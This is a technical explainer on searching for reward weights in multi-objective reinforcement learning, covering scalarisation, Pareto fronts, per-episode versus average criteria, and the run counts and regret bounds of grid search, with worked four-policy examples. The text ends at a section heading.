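# Searching for reward weights when a policy must satisfy several objectives: cost, guarantees and alternatives to grid search

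## Reward weights and the problem of choosing them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, which its designer sets to be high when the outcome is good and low or negative when it is bad. Few real tasks have only one kind of good outcome. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a water reservoir with a power plant, where people want electricity, irrigation and no floods. The common approach is to give a positive reward for power, a negative one for every time step in which irrigation falls short and a large penalty for a flood, then train the agent on the total.

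The relative sizes of the reward weights determine how the agent trades power generation against flood risk, and nothing in the task supplies them. Designers mostly find them by training an agent, watching what it does, changing the weights and training again. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier studies of reward design and describes this trial and error as nearly universal among expert practitioners. Each attempt can require a full round of training, and a search that ends in acceptable behaviour may still have missed something much better.

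### From one reward to several

The standard model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function, a probability distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ. The transition function gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The reward function assigns a number to each such step, and the discount factor (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less. The process is called Markov because the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action.

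A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it gives the probability of each action in every state. Following a policy produces a stream of rewards, and their discounted sum, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, is the return. The return depends on chance at every step, so designers compare policies by expected return. With a single reward, either one of two policies has a higher expected return from a given starting point or they tie.

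Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, change only the model's reward function, which now produces a list of numbers, one per objective. An objective is one thing the policy should achieve or respect. The expected return becomes a list too, the policy's return vector **V**. Policies no longer have a clear ranking, because one may earn more on the task and another more on safety, and the model has no rule for deciding which is better.

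Linear scalarisation restores the ranking. The designer picks a weight for each objective and scores a policy by the weighted sum of its returns, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …. The method is popular because weighting the returns at the end gives the same score as weighting the rewards at every step and then adding them up. Suppose an agent earns (3, 0) at its first step and (2, 4) at its second, with a discount factor of 0.9. Its return vector is (4.8, 3.6), and weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give a score of 0.75 × 4.8 + 0.25 × 3.6 = 4.5. Weighting the rewards first gives 2.25 at step one and 2.5 at step two, and their discounted sum is also 2.25 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 4.5.

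A problem with several rewards and fixed weights is an ordinary problem with one reward, and any standard algorithm can solve it. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) lists the same equivalence for any number of bounded rewards. According to *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), many methods that look different, including population-based search and constrained training, are still based on a weighted sum.

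The weight space is the set of all weight vectors under consideration. By convention, the weights are non-negative and sum to one. Fixing the sum loses no generality, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number does not change the ranking of policies. It also removes one degree of freedom, so two objectives need only one number and ten objectives need nine.

### Why "behave well" becomes several rewards

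The literature on value alignment, which studies how to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, gives some reasons to split the reward for good behaviour into several objectives. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) warn that an agent maximising a wrong or incomplete reward can behave very differently from what anyone wanted. They argue that treating each aspect of alignment as its own objective may produce behaviour that is difficult or impossible to get from a single numerical reward.

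In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) distinguish what a value means from how much it matters. Each value has a reward function that measures how well an action in a given state accords with it. A person's value system is a set of positive weights on those rewards that sum to one. They assume that members of a society nearly agree on what the values mean but can differ greatly on how important each one is. If that assumption holds, the designer can write the rewards once and use different weights to represent people's disagreements.

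Another reason to use several objectives is to protect against a badly chosen target. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert point out in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* that each objective can act as a safety check on the others. An agent that pursued only human happiness might keep people in comfortable captivity, which a separate objective for human autonomy would penalize.

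Such designs are common in machine ethics, the field that studies how to get ethical behaviour from autonomous systems. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed work from before January 2024 and listed 13 papers that used multi-objective reinforcement learning and 14 that used ordinary reinforcement learning. One recurring test in their review is a "public civility game", in which an agent has two objectives, reaching its goal and behaving civilly. Rubbish blocks its way, and it must learn to take the rubbish to a bin instead of throwing it at the other agents.

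A commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues objected that this is still single-objective learning with a more complicated objective. The objection is correct for fixed weights, as the algebra above shows. But separate rewards still make it possible to inspect the return on each objective and to change the weights later, as the same commenter noted. Hayes and colleagues illustrate the benefit of inspection with a robot that has smashed a vase. If the robot has only one combined value, it can report only that swerving would have scored 3.451 lower. With separate values, it can report that swerving would have saved the vase and raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%, and the owner can then disagree with the estimate or with the priority.

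When a reward is split into separate values, somebody must choose their weights, and the space of possible weights grows with every value added. Most multi-objective methods work efficiently for only a few objectives, and Vamplew and colleagues put the usual number in the literature at two to four. Covering the values in Schwartz's theory of basic human values, a well-known scheme in psychology, would require ten objectives.

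### Two loops and an outer criterion

Searching for reward weights uses two nested loops. In the outer loop, the designer or a program picks a weight vector, judges the policy trained with it, and then picks the next vector. The inner loop trains a policy on the weighted reward, with the weights held fixed. One pass of the inner loop, with one weight vector and one random seed (the number that determines the chance elements of training), is a training run. Training runs are the natural unit for measuring how much computation a search takes.

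Comparing policies trained with different weights requires a separate measure, the outer criterion. The weighted reward cannot serve as this measure because it changes whenever the weights change. A policy with a return of 50 under one set of weights is not necessarily better than a policy with a return of 5 under another.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had eleven reinforcement learning practitioners tune the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. The researchers judged each final set of weights by the share of test flights in which the craft landed with at least one leg on the pad, regardless of the reward it earned. For each set, they trained policies with five seeds, took five snapshots of each policy near the end of training and flew each snapshot five times, for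 a total of 125 flights per set of weights.

Five of the practitioners could see only how their weights scored pairs of recorded flights that an expert had ranked. Their weights produced agents that landed on the pad 20% of the time on average. The other six also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with the expert's rankings, and their agents landed on the pad 63% of the time. The difference is statistically significant, but its size is a rough estimate because the groups were small. The amount of work is perhaps more informative, since practitioners without the score adjusted their weights 50 times on average and those with it adjusted them 44 times. Nobody trained an agent between adjustments because that would have taken too long for a live study. Training with five seeds for each of 50 adjustments would have required 250 runs.

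A program can also run the outer loop. In *A Multi-Agent system for Multi-Objective constrained optimization* (2026), a second learning agent sets the weight vector and holds it constant for a stretch of the first agent's training. The idea comes from work on "optimal rewards", which treats the agent's reward as something designed to serve a fixed outside goal and allows it to differ from that goal. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) uses an outer loop that proposes whole reward functions and learns from how the resulting policies perform on validation tasks. Performance also rose on separate test tasks, an important check because an outer loop can overfit the criterion it optimizes.

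A criterion based only on return vectors can miss important differences in how policies behave. Mone and colleagues built a variant of a standard test problem in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it, with treasures on both sides of the map. Policies with nearly the same returns sent the submarine in opposite directions, which would matter a great deal if the waters on one side belonged to another country.

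The outer loop also cannot fix rewards that measure the wrong things. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tested whether adjusting the weights of existing reward components would be enough in a racing simulator. The adjustment sometimes improved performance, but it was not always enough.

### Four policies, two objectives

To see how weights affect the choice of policy, suppose an agent has only four policies available and the designer cares about two objectives, the task and safety. The return vectors, with the task first, are A = (10, 0), B = (8, 5), C = (4, 7) and D = (2, 10). Let s be the weight on safety and 1 − s the weight on the task, and suppose training always finds the policy with the highest weighted return.

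| Policy | Task | Safety | Weighted return | Optimal for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 − 10s | s below 2/7 (about 0.286) |
| B | 8 | 5 | 8 − 3s | s between 2/7 and 6/11 |
| C | 4 | 7 | 4 + 3s | no value of s |
| D | 2 | 10 | 2 + 8s | s above 6/11 (about 0.545) |

Each weighted return is a straight line in s, and the optimal policy at any s is the one whose line is highest there. The lines for A and B cross where 10 − 10s = 8 − 3s, at s = 2/7. The lines for B and D cross where 8 − 3s = 2 + 8s, at s = 6/11. These are the problem's two critical weights, the weights at which the optimal policy changes.

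Many designers leave the task reward unweighted and maximize "task plus λ times safety". For s below 1, this is equivalent to weighting the task by 1 − s and safety by s, because dividing every weighted return by 1 − s does not change which is largest. The weight on safety becomes λ = s/(1 − s). A then scores 10, B scores 8 + 5λ and D scores 2 + 10λ, so the critical weights are λ = 0.4, where A and B tie, and λ = 1.2, where B and D tie.

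The example illustrates a warning from Hayes and colleagues that doubling the weight on an objective does not double the result. Raising λ from 0.5 to 1 changes nothing, since B is optimal at both values. Raising it from 1 to 2 doubles the safety return from 5 to 10 and cuts the task return from 8 to 2. Every value of s from 0.29 to 0.54 yields the same policy, while 0.55 yields a very different one.

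This may help to reconcile two seemingly conflicting reports from practice. Mone and colleagues warn that small weight changes can produce drastically different behaviour. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025), a study of simulated arm movements, found behaviour quite robust. In one task, when the reward had no penalty for effort, any success bonus between 0.5 and 100 led to 100% accuracy. When the reward did include effort, its balance against the distance term mattered. Behaviour looks robust to a designer whose weights are well inside an interval, but fragile to one whose weights are near a critical value. Problems with many more policies have more switches between them, and the switches are often smaller.

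The units of each reward also matter, so equal weights are not a neutral starting point. If the designer measured safety on a scale ten times finer, the safety returns would be 0, 50, 70 and 100, and the critical values of λ would fall to 0.04 and 0.12. Equal weights select B on the old scale and D on the new one, even though every policy behaves the same as before. Smith and colleagues call this the objective calibration problem.

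A policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. Here it contains all four policies, since switching from any one to any other makes at least one objective worse. A convex coverage set contains an optimal policy for every possible weight vector, and each of its members is optimal for at least one. Here it consists of A, B and D. C is on the front but not in the coverage set because the coverage set is defined using only weighted sums of the objectives.

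### Three jobs that look alike

"Finding the right weights" can mean at least three things, and a method that does one of them well may be useless for another.

The most common goal is to find one acceptable policy. Suppose the designer wants the highest task return possible with a safety return of at least 5. The answer is B, which any s between 2/7 and 6/11 will produce, and the search can stop at the first success. *MORL-A2C* (2026), a study of recommender systems, describes training a single policy on a weighted sum as the predominant choice in practice when approximating the whole front would take too many resources.

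The weakness of choosing weights this way is that the designer sees only the policies that the search happened to produce. Hayes and colleagues call the process semi-blind and compare two studies of a wet clutch. This mechanical part should engage both quickly and smoothly. The first study used one combined reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several ways of combining the objectives and found better policies than the first reported.

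A second task is to find weights under which every optimal policy respects a given value. In the civility game, for example, the designer may want every optimal policy to take the rubbish to the bin. Training one agent that does so does not show that all optimal policies do. In the four-policy example, if respecting the value means a safety return of 10, the weight must be strictly greater than 6/11. At exactly 6/11, B and D tie at 70/11 (about 6.36), and training could return either. To be sure of this boundary, the designer has to know something about the policies that training did not return, particularly B. Even then, the guarantee covers only optimal policies, so it does not apply to an agent whose training stopped short of the optimum.

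The remaining job is to cover all possible weights, so that a good policy is ready whichever weights apply. Roijers and colleagues describe a public transport system that should keep both travel times and pollution low. Economists can put a price on commuters' lost time, and pollution credits trade on a market, so the weights are real prices, but they change daily and computing a new plan each day may be infeasible. The operator can instead compute a coverage set in advance and look up the best policy each morning. If the set contains A, B and D and the safety price is λ = 0.9, the policies score 10, 12.5 and 11, so the operator runs B.

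If the trade-off between the objectives were fixed and known from the start, a designer could train a policy on one weighted reward with an ordinary learning algorithm and would not need to search for weights. In the transport case, the weights express what people want. A designer looking for one acceptable policy instead adjusts the weights until the policy behaves well. A λ of 0.9 may produce good behaviour even if nobody values safety nine-tenths as much as the task.

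Coverage also helps when nobody can state the weights. Roijers and colleagues describe another case, in which a committee must decide on a new train line that would make the transport system more efficient but spoil a beautiful view, and its members disagree. To put a weight on beauty, they would have to judge hypothetical trade-offs, which people find much harder than choosing between actual alternatives. The committee can instead look at the return vectors of the computed policies and choose a policy.

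## Stating the requirement: what reward weights can and cannot express

A weighted sum sets a single exchange rate between the objectives. At λ = 0.9, a unit of safety is worth nine-tenths of a unit of task return, whether the policy has plenty of safety or almost none. The transport operator's market prices work this way, but many requirements do not. If safety must reach 7, every unit up to 7 is essential and any beyond that add no value. If safety has strict priority, no gain in task return can justify a loss of safety. A requirement may also apply to every episode (one run of the task from start to finish), in which case a single bad episode violates it even if the average is good.

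The form of the requirement determines whether a search over weights can succeed, so the designer should settle it first. The table applies five requirements to the policies A = (10, 0), B = (8, 5), C = (4, 7) and D = (2, 10), assuming that each policy's returns don't vary between episodes. In the third column, the agent may also choose one of the four policies at random before each episode.

| Requirement | Best single policy | Best with random choice | Weights that select it |
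|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off: a unit of safety is worth 0.9 units of task | B | B | λ = 0.9 (s ≈ 0.47) |
| Average safety of at least 5, then the most task return | B | B | s between 2/7 and 6/11 |
| Average safety of at least 7, then the most task return | C | B in 60% of episodes, D in 40% | None |
| Strict priority for safety, then the most task return | D | D | s above 6/11 |
| Safety of at least 7 in every episode, then the most task return | C | C | None |

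### Why no weights select C

The four policies can be plotted with task return on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical. For fixed weights, all points with the same weighted return lie on a straight line, and higher weighted returns lie on parallel lines further out. The best policy is the last achievable point the line touches as it slides outward. That point lies on the edge of the convex hull, the shape of a rubber band stretched around all the points. Changing the weights tilts the line and can move the contact from A to B or D, but no weights select a point in a dent, because it lies inside the hull.

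The edge from B to D passes through (4, 8.33), and C lies below it at (4, 7). C beats B only when s is above 2/3 and beats D only when s is below 0.4, so no value of s makes C the best of the three.

Sometimes the dent contains the outcome people want most. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) describe a robot taxi with three time steps before it must recharge. It can serve three rides in one neighbourhood, two in the other, or one in each. The return vectors are (3, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), and no weights make the even-handed option, (1, 1), the best.

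This is why linear weights are often said to miss the non-convex parts of a Pareto front. The claim holds for deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, but it is weaker when policies may randomise. If the agent tosses a fair coin before each episode and follows B on heads and D on tails, its expected return is (5, 7.5), which beats C on both objectives. Following B 60% of the time and D 40% gives (5.6, 7), the same safety as C with 1.6 more task return. C is therefore not on the Pareto front when mixtures count as policies. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) notes that such mixtures dominate the non-convex part of a front in general.

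### The convexity result and its conditions

The agent does not even need to choose a policy at random before each episode. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning: Convexity, Stationarity and Pareto Optimality*, proved a similar result for stationary stochastic policies, which depend only on the current state and may choose at random among several actions. The set of expected returns these policies can achieve is convex, meaning it contains every point on the line segment between any two of its members. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises the weighted return for some non-negative weights that are not all zero. Earlier proofs covered agents that draw a whole policy at random or change their behaviour over time, whereas modern algorithms usually train stationary policies.

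The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, and an infinite horizon with a discount factor below 1. It covers expected returns from a given starting state or distribution of starting states, but not how widely returns vary between episodes.

*A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hung and colleagues, 2026) cites the result as showing that training on a weighted sum can achieve any point on the Pareto front. This is true in principle but overstates what works in practice, as Lu, Herman and Yu explain. Almost every weight vector leads to a corner of the hull, where the policy is deterministic. The points between two corners are optimal only at one exact weight, where they all tie. At s = 6/11, every mixture of B and D scores the same as B or D alone, so the reward does not favour the 60/40 mixture that the designer wants.

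The proposed remedy adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, such as the entropy of the policy's action probabilities, which is highest when the policy spreads its choices evenly. The bonus rounds off the corners, so a small change in the weights produces a small change in the returns. Suppose the agent in the four-policy example receives 0.25 times the entropy of its choice among the policies. At s = 0.54 it does best by choosing B 54% of the time, D 43% and C 3%, for an expected return of about (5.3, 7.2). At s = 0.55 the return moves to about (4.7, 7.7). Without the bonus, the agent switches from B to D over the same step. However, the bonus makes the agent sometimes pick inferior policies. In the paper's tests on a simulated hopping robot, the largest bonus lowered final performance.

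### Rankings that no single reward can reproduce

According to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), a designer can always avoid these limits for a single stationary, deterministic policy by writing one reward instead of a weighted sum. For example, a reward given only for the actions C takes would make C optimal, but the designer would have to know C already to write it.

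They therefore set a stricter test, under which the reward must rank all policies in the same order as the requirement does. The full ranking matters because training on a complex task seldom finds the exact optimum, so the policy it produces depends on which policies score close to that optimum. They prove that if any reward based only on the current state and action reproduces the ranking, some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. The result resembles the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which derives a weighted sum of individual utilities from conditions on a group's preferences.

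Several natural requirements fail the test, including strict priority, maximising the worst-performing objective, counting how many thresholds a policy meets, and maximising one objective subject to a minimum on another. They pass only in degenerate cases, such as when every policy meets the threshold.

Suppose that in the four-policy example, more safety is better below the threshold of 5 and more task return is better above it. The correct order, from best to worst, is then B, C, D, A. No weight gives this order, because weighted returns put C above D only when s is below 0.4 and D above A only when s is above 4/9 (about 0.444). At s = 0.3, B is optimal with a score of 7.1, but A, which has no safety, scores 7.0, so training that stops 2% short of the optimum could produce A. At s = 0.5, B is still optimal with 6.5 and A comes last with 5, which leaves much more room for imperfect training.

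A weighted sum also fails to express strict priority, though less obviously. Any s above 2/3 ranks the four policies correctly as D, C, B, A. But a mixture of 51% D and 49% A earns (5.92, 5.1), which strict priority places above B because 5.1 exceeds 5. The weighted sum ranks the mixture above B only if s is above 0.954. Mixtures with a smaller safety lead over B need a still higher s. No s below 1 is high enough for all of them, and at s = 1 the task no longer affects the ranking.

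Skalse and Abate also consider requirements about what remains possible, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". They prove that no ordinary reward expresses such a requirement in every environment, though in one known environment a designer could list the states that have no way back and penalise them.

### Good on average or good every time

Requirements that a weighted sum cannot express need a utility function, a rule that turns a return vector into a single number in some other way. The designer must decide whether to apply it to the average return or to each episode. Roijers and colleagues compare a gamble that pays (3, 0) or (0, 3) with equal probability against a sure (1, 1). If the utility is the product of the two returns, and discounting is left out, the results are:

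- Utility of the expected return: 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 for the gamble and 1 × 1 = 1 for the sure option.
- Expected utility of each episode: ½(3 × 0) + ½(0 × 3) = 0 for the gamble and 1 for the sure option.

Researchers call these criteria the scalarised expected return (SER) and the expected scalarised return (ESR). Hayes and colleagues point out that they lead to the same policies when the utility is linear, so a designer who only adjusts weights doesn't have to choose between them.

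The choice depends on how people will use the policy. *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) cites a rule from Roijers and colleagues that the utility of the expected return suits a policy used many times with returns that accumulate, such as one for a delivery fleet with an annual emissions cap. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) argues that medical treatment is different because each patient cares about their own balance of cure and side effects and does not benefit from a good average across patients.

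Randomising is unacceptable in cases like the patient's, where a good outcome for one person cannot make up for a bad outcome for another. The 60/40 mixture of B and D is the best choice if average safety must be at least 7, but if every episode must reach 7, the mixture fails 60% of the time and C is the best policy. Randomising may also be unacceptable when people in the same position must receive the same treatment, or when an inspector must be able to predict what the agent will do. Even a deterministic policy's outcomes can vary between episodes, because of chance events in the environment.

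Choosing a criterion does not ensure that the training algorithm optimises it. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that widely used methods, which choose actions by their estimated future returns, can miss the policy that maximises the utility of the expected return when state transitions are random. If episodes matter individually but nobody can state the utility function, the designer can compare whole distributions of returns. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) uses a form of stochastic dominance to decide which policies to keep.

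### Giving the agent its running totals

A second theorem from Skalse and Abate shows that ordinary rewards cannot express most per-episode utilities. For discount factors of at least 0.5, no reward based only on the current state and action can produce a return that is a curved function of the original return on every sequence of states and actions. This excludes the standard ways of expressing risk aversion, for example a preference for a certain return of 5 over an even chance of 11 or 0. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on what the agent has already earned, and the current state may not contain that information.

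Peng and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that maximises the product of two returns and can still earn either (1, 1) or (10, 0). If it has earned nothing so far, it should take (1, 1), for a product of 1 instead of 0. If it already has (0, 10), the totals would be (1, 11) or (10, 10), so it should take (10, 0) for a product of 100 instead of 11.

They solve this by letting the policy depend on the running totals and the time left as well as the state. The algorithm rounds the totals down to a grid and works backwards from the last step, computing the best action for every combination of state, totals and time left. For any chosen error ε, a fine enough grid guarantees a policy whose expected utility is within ε of the best possible.

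The running time is polynomial in the number of states and actions but exponential in the number of objectives. With 100 steps, rewards of at most 1 per step and a grid spacing of 1, there are about 10,000 combinations of totals for two objectives and 10 billion for five. The guarantee assumes deterministic rewards, a utility function without jumps and known transition probabilities, though an extension learns the probabilities. A rule that scores an episode zero whenever safety falls below 7 has a jump, so the designer would have to replace the jump with a slope, and a steeper slope needs a finer grid.

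In a simulated taxi problem with two groups of passengers, the algorithm scored 7.56 on the square root of the product of the two groups' rewards, against 6.41 for the best alternative and 0 for an equally weighted sum. The researchers tried no other weights, so this result does not show how well a search over weights would have done. When the goal was to maximise the worse-off group's reward, a method that switched between single-group policies scored 4.07, against the algorithm's 3.00. This does not contradict the algorithm's guarantee, which requires a finer grid than the experiments used.

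### An experiment with ethical limits

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, tested whether the choice of criterion matters for ethical behaviour. They trained agents in Craftax, a survival game, and set three rules: no killing harmless animals, no harvesting more than eight units of wood per episode, and no killing hostile creatures from more than five tiles away. Breaking these rules earns extra points in the game, but each violation added −10 to a separate ethical reward.

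The researchers compared four training methods. The first added fixed penalties to the game reward, and some versions also ended the episode after one or four violations. The second weighted the ethical reward, with five weights tested from 0.1 to 10. The third used a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that is adjusted during training until the average number of violations meets a budget. The fourth maximised a per-episode utility that includes almost all of the game return while violations stay within a budget, and almost none of it once they exceed the budget. With a budget of one, an episode with a game return of 34 has a utility of about 32.9 after one violation and −1.9 after two. The agent also receives its running totals as input, as in Peng and colleagues' method.

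The study took 183 training runs of about three hours each on an H100 GPU, with three seeds per setting. The researchers then ran every agent in the same test environment, which counted all violations and never ended an episode because of one. Each setting completed about 2,400 test episodes. The results for the rule against killing animals were:

| Method | Mean game return | Violations per step | Episodes with more than one violation | Mean violations in the worst tenth of episodes |
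|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode utility, budget of 1 | 34.2 | 0.0017 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrange multiplier, average budget of 0.5 | 34.3 | 0.0016 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 0.0030 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The fairest comparison is with the Lagrange multiplier, since the two agents have nearly the same return and violation rate. The per-episode agent broke the limit about a third as often, although both rarely did. The paper describes the comparison with the fixed weight as favouring the fixed weight, because that agent had a higher return. But that agent also had almost twice as many violations per step, so part of the gap comes from its laxer setting. A control agent with a linear objective and the same running totals did not match the per-episode agent's results, which suggests that the objective made the difference, not the extra information.

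The gap was larger for the wood rule, but the evidence is weaker. The per-episode agent had more than one violation in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the Lagrange multiplier. Its worst tenth of episodes averaged only 1.14 violations, but in a single pool of episodes that average would have to be at least two. The figures are probably averages over seeds with very different results, and the authors report that one seed collapsed. The third rule didn't help compare the methods because even unconstrained agents almost never broke it.

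All four methods fell on the same curve of mean return against mean violations, so an evaluation that reported only means would have found them equally good. Expected totals depend only on how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, so they can be the same whether violations are spread out or bunched together. An agent that commits one violation in every second episode and an agent that commits five in every tenth episode both average 0.5, but only the first respects a limit of one per episode. Some weighting can also match any point on the curve of means, by the same convexity argument as before.

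For limits on power or bandwidth, where a low-use episode can offset a high-use one, Singh and colleagues consider the mean the correct target and methods simpler than per-episode training sufficient. Their results come from a single game, and the per-episode agent still broke its limit occasionally.

### Writing down the outer criterion

The designer can settle most of these questions before the first training run:

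1. Decide whether a good episode can make up for a bad one. If it can, judge averages. If not, judge each episode.
2. Write the requirement with numbers and units, for example "safety of at least 7 in every episode, and the highest mean task return among policies that achieve this".
3. Decide whether the agent may randomise, and ask the people affected if the answer is unclear.
4. Turn the sentence into a formula that scores recorded test episodes, and fix the number of episodes. For a per-episode limit, include the share of episodes that break it and the average of the worst tenth. If a policy breaks the limit in fewer than 1% of episodes, showing this with 95% confidence takes at least 299 test episodes without a breach.
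5. Try the formula on invented return vectors. Under the requirement in step 2, C should come first and D second, while A, B and the coin toss should fail. This check is especially important if the formula was fitted to examples. In one case, Singh and colleagues fitted a utility to episodes with at most one violation, and it scored three violations above one.
6. Choose the search method to match the requirement. A constant exchange rate suits a search over weights. An average threshold may call for constrained training, and strict priority for a weight large enough to secure it. For a limit on every episode, give the agent its running totals and train on the non-linear utility directly.

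## Grid search and random search: the number of runs and what they guarantee

The simplest way to search is to fix a list of weight vectors in advance, train a policy with each, score every policy on the outer criterion and keep the best. Grid search spaces the vectors evenly, and random search draws them at random. Neither method uses earlier results to choose later vectors, so a designer with enough machines can start all the runs at once. The designer can also calculate beforehand how many runs either method needs and what a successful search would guarantee.

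### Counting the runs

If the task reward keeps a weight of 1 and the designer tries k values for each of d penalty weights, grid search tests every combination, which takes k^d training runs per seed. Seven values for each of three penalties require 343 runs, or 1,715 with five seeds, and a fourth penalty multiplies either figure by seven.

The count is smaller when the weights must sum to one. With a step of 1/m, choosing a weight vector means dividing m steps among d objectives, and there are C(m + d − 1, d − 1) ways to do that, where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things out of n. A step of 0.1 (m = 10) gives these totals:

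| Objectives | Runs with one seed | Runs with five seeds | Time for one seed, at an hour per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 55 | 11 hours |
| 3 | 66 | 330 | 3 days |
| 5 | 1,001 | 5,005 | 6 weeks |
| 8 | 19,448 | 97,240 | 2.2 years |

An hour per run is realistic for simulated robots. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026), which searches over whole reward functions and not only their weights, reports that training and evaluating one candidate took an average of 42 minutes for a robot-hand task and 72 minutes for a walking robot. A hundred machines would finish the eight-objective grid in about eight days, but the total computation would stay the same. The number of runs matters less when a designer can vary the weights over existing models, as some language-model developers do with a coarse grid followed by a finer one.

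The easiest way to reduce the number of runs is to use fewer seeds. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, every method searches with a single seed, and only the best rewards are run with five more. For the 343-run grid, giving five more seeds to the best weight vector makes 348 runs, compared with 2,058 if every vector gets six seeds. The risk is that a good weight vector scores poorly on its first seed by chance and is discarded, so the extra seeds go to another vector.

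Researchers still run large grids when each run takes little computation. Petrowski and Gašić (2026), in *Exploration Through Introspection*, tuned the reward of an agent that looks for food on a board of 49 squares and receives an internal "pain" signal. They limited the grid to seven values for each of four reward weights and a few values for settings such as the learning rate, "to save computational resources", but this still left 312,130 reward functions for each of two environments. They simulated 300 lifetimes with each reward function, or about 94 million lifetimes per environment. This was feasible because a lifetime lasted only 2,500 or 5,000 steps.

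### A grid of 343 runs that found nothing

Training usually takes far longer than that. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) ran three grid searches on a navigation task from video-game development, training for 3 million steps per run. The agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and having energy left 99% of the time. It received a penalty at every step where it broke a requirement. The researchers tried seven sizes for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and evaluated every policy on 1,000 episodes.

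| Requirements | Runs | Policies that met every requirement and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many (all seven met the requirement) |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

Looking at the marker hardly interferes with reaching the goal, so every penalty was large enough and many were not too large. Avoiding lava interferes much more, and most policies in the second grid either broke a requirement or did the task poorly. The only penalty pairs that worked were 0.1 with 2 and 0.25 with 1. The last grid used just over a billion training steps and produced no usable policy.

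Roy and colleagues conclude that tuning reward weights does not scale, though they allow that expert knowledge or a better search strategy would help somewhat. Their experiment supports this conclusion for the grid they tested, but the failure could have several causes. Good weights may lie between the grid's points or outside its range. They also ran each combination only once, and a longer run or another seed might have succeeded. The same researchers trained other agents with constraints instead of fixed weights. Those agents met five requirements at once and reached the goal, so the behaviour was possible, but they trained for 10 million steps, more than three times as long.

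### What a grid does guarantee

A grid does offer a guarantee about regret, the weighted return that a policy loses against the best policy for the same weights. Suppose training at a grid point **w** finds the optimal policy there, with return vector **V**. The designer then needs a policy for other weights, **w′**, where the best possible return vector is **V′**. Writing **w**·**V** for the weighted return, the regret of using the old policy is **w′**·**V′** − **w′**·**V**, which splits into two parts:

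regret = **w**·(**V′** − **V**) + (**w′** − **w**)·(**V′** − **V**)

The first part is zero or negative, because no policy beats **V** at **w**. The second part multiplies the change in each weight by the difference in return on that objective and adds up the results. If R is the largest difference between any two policies' returns on any objective, this sum is at most R times the total change in the weights, |w′₁ − w₁| + |w′₂ − w₂| + …. Mathematicians call this total the L1 distance. The guarantee is therefore:

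regret ≤ R × (L1 distance between **w** and **w′**)

If training at **w** stops ε short of the optimum, the first part can be as large as ε, and the bound rises by ε.

In the four-policy example, R is 10, the difference in safety between A and D. With safety weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, every s lies within 0.05 of a grid point. The task weight shifts by the same amount in the other direction, so the L1 distance is at most 0.1 and the regret at most 1. The actual worst case is smaller. At s = 0.25, halfway between two grid points, A scores 7.5 and B, the policy trained at 0.3, scores 7.25, a regret of 0.25. If the designer instead scores every trained policy at the new weights and uses the best one, the regret is zero for every s, because the eleven runs find A, B and D.

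For a fixed step, the guarantee weakens as objectives are added. On a grid with d objectives and step 1/m, a weight vector can be as far as d/(2m) from the nearest grid point (slightly less when d is odd). At a step of 0.1, this distance is 0.1 for two objectives and 0.4 for eight. With eight objectives, the grid therefore takes 19,448 runs and guarantees a regret of at most 0.4R. Reducing this bound to 0.1R would require a step of 0.025 and 62,891,499 runs.

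### Small regret can hide a broken requirement

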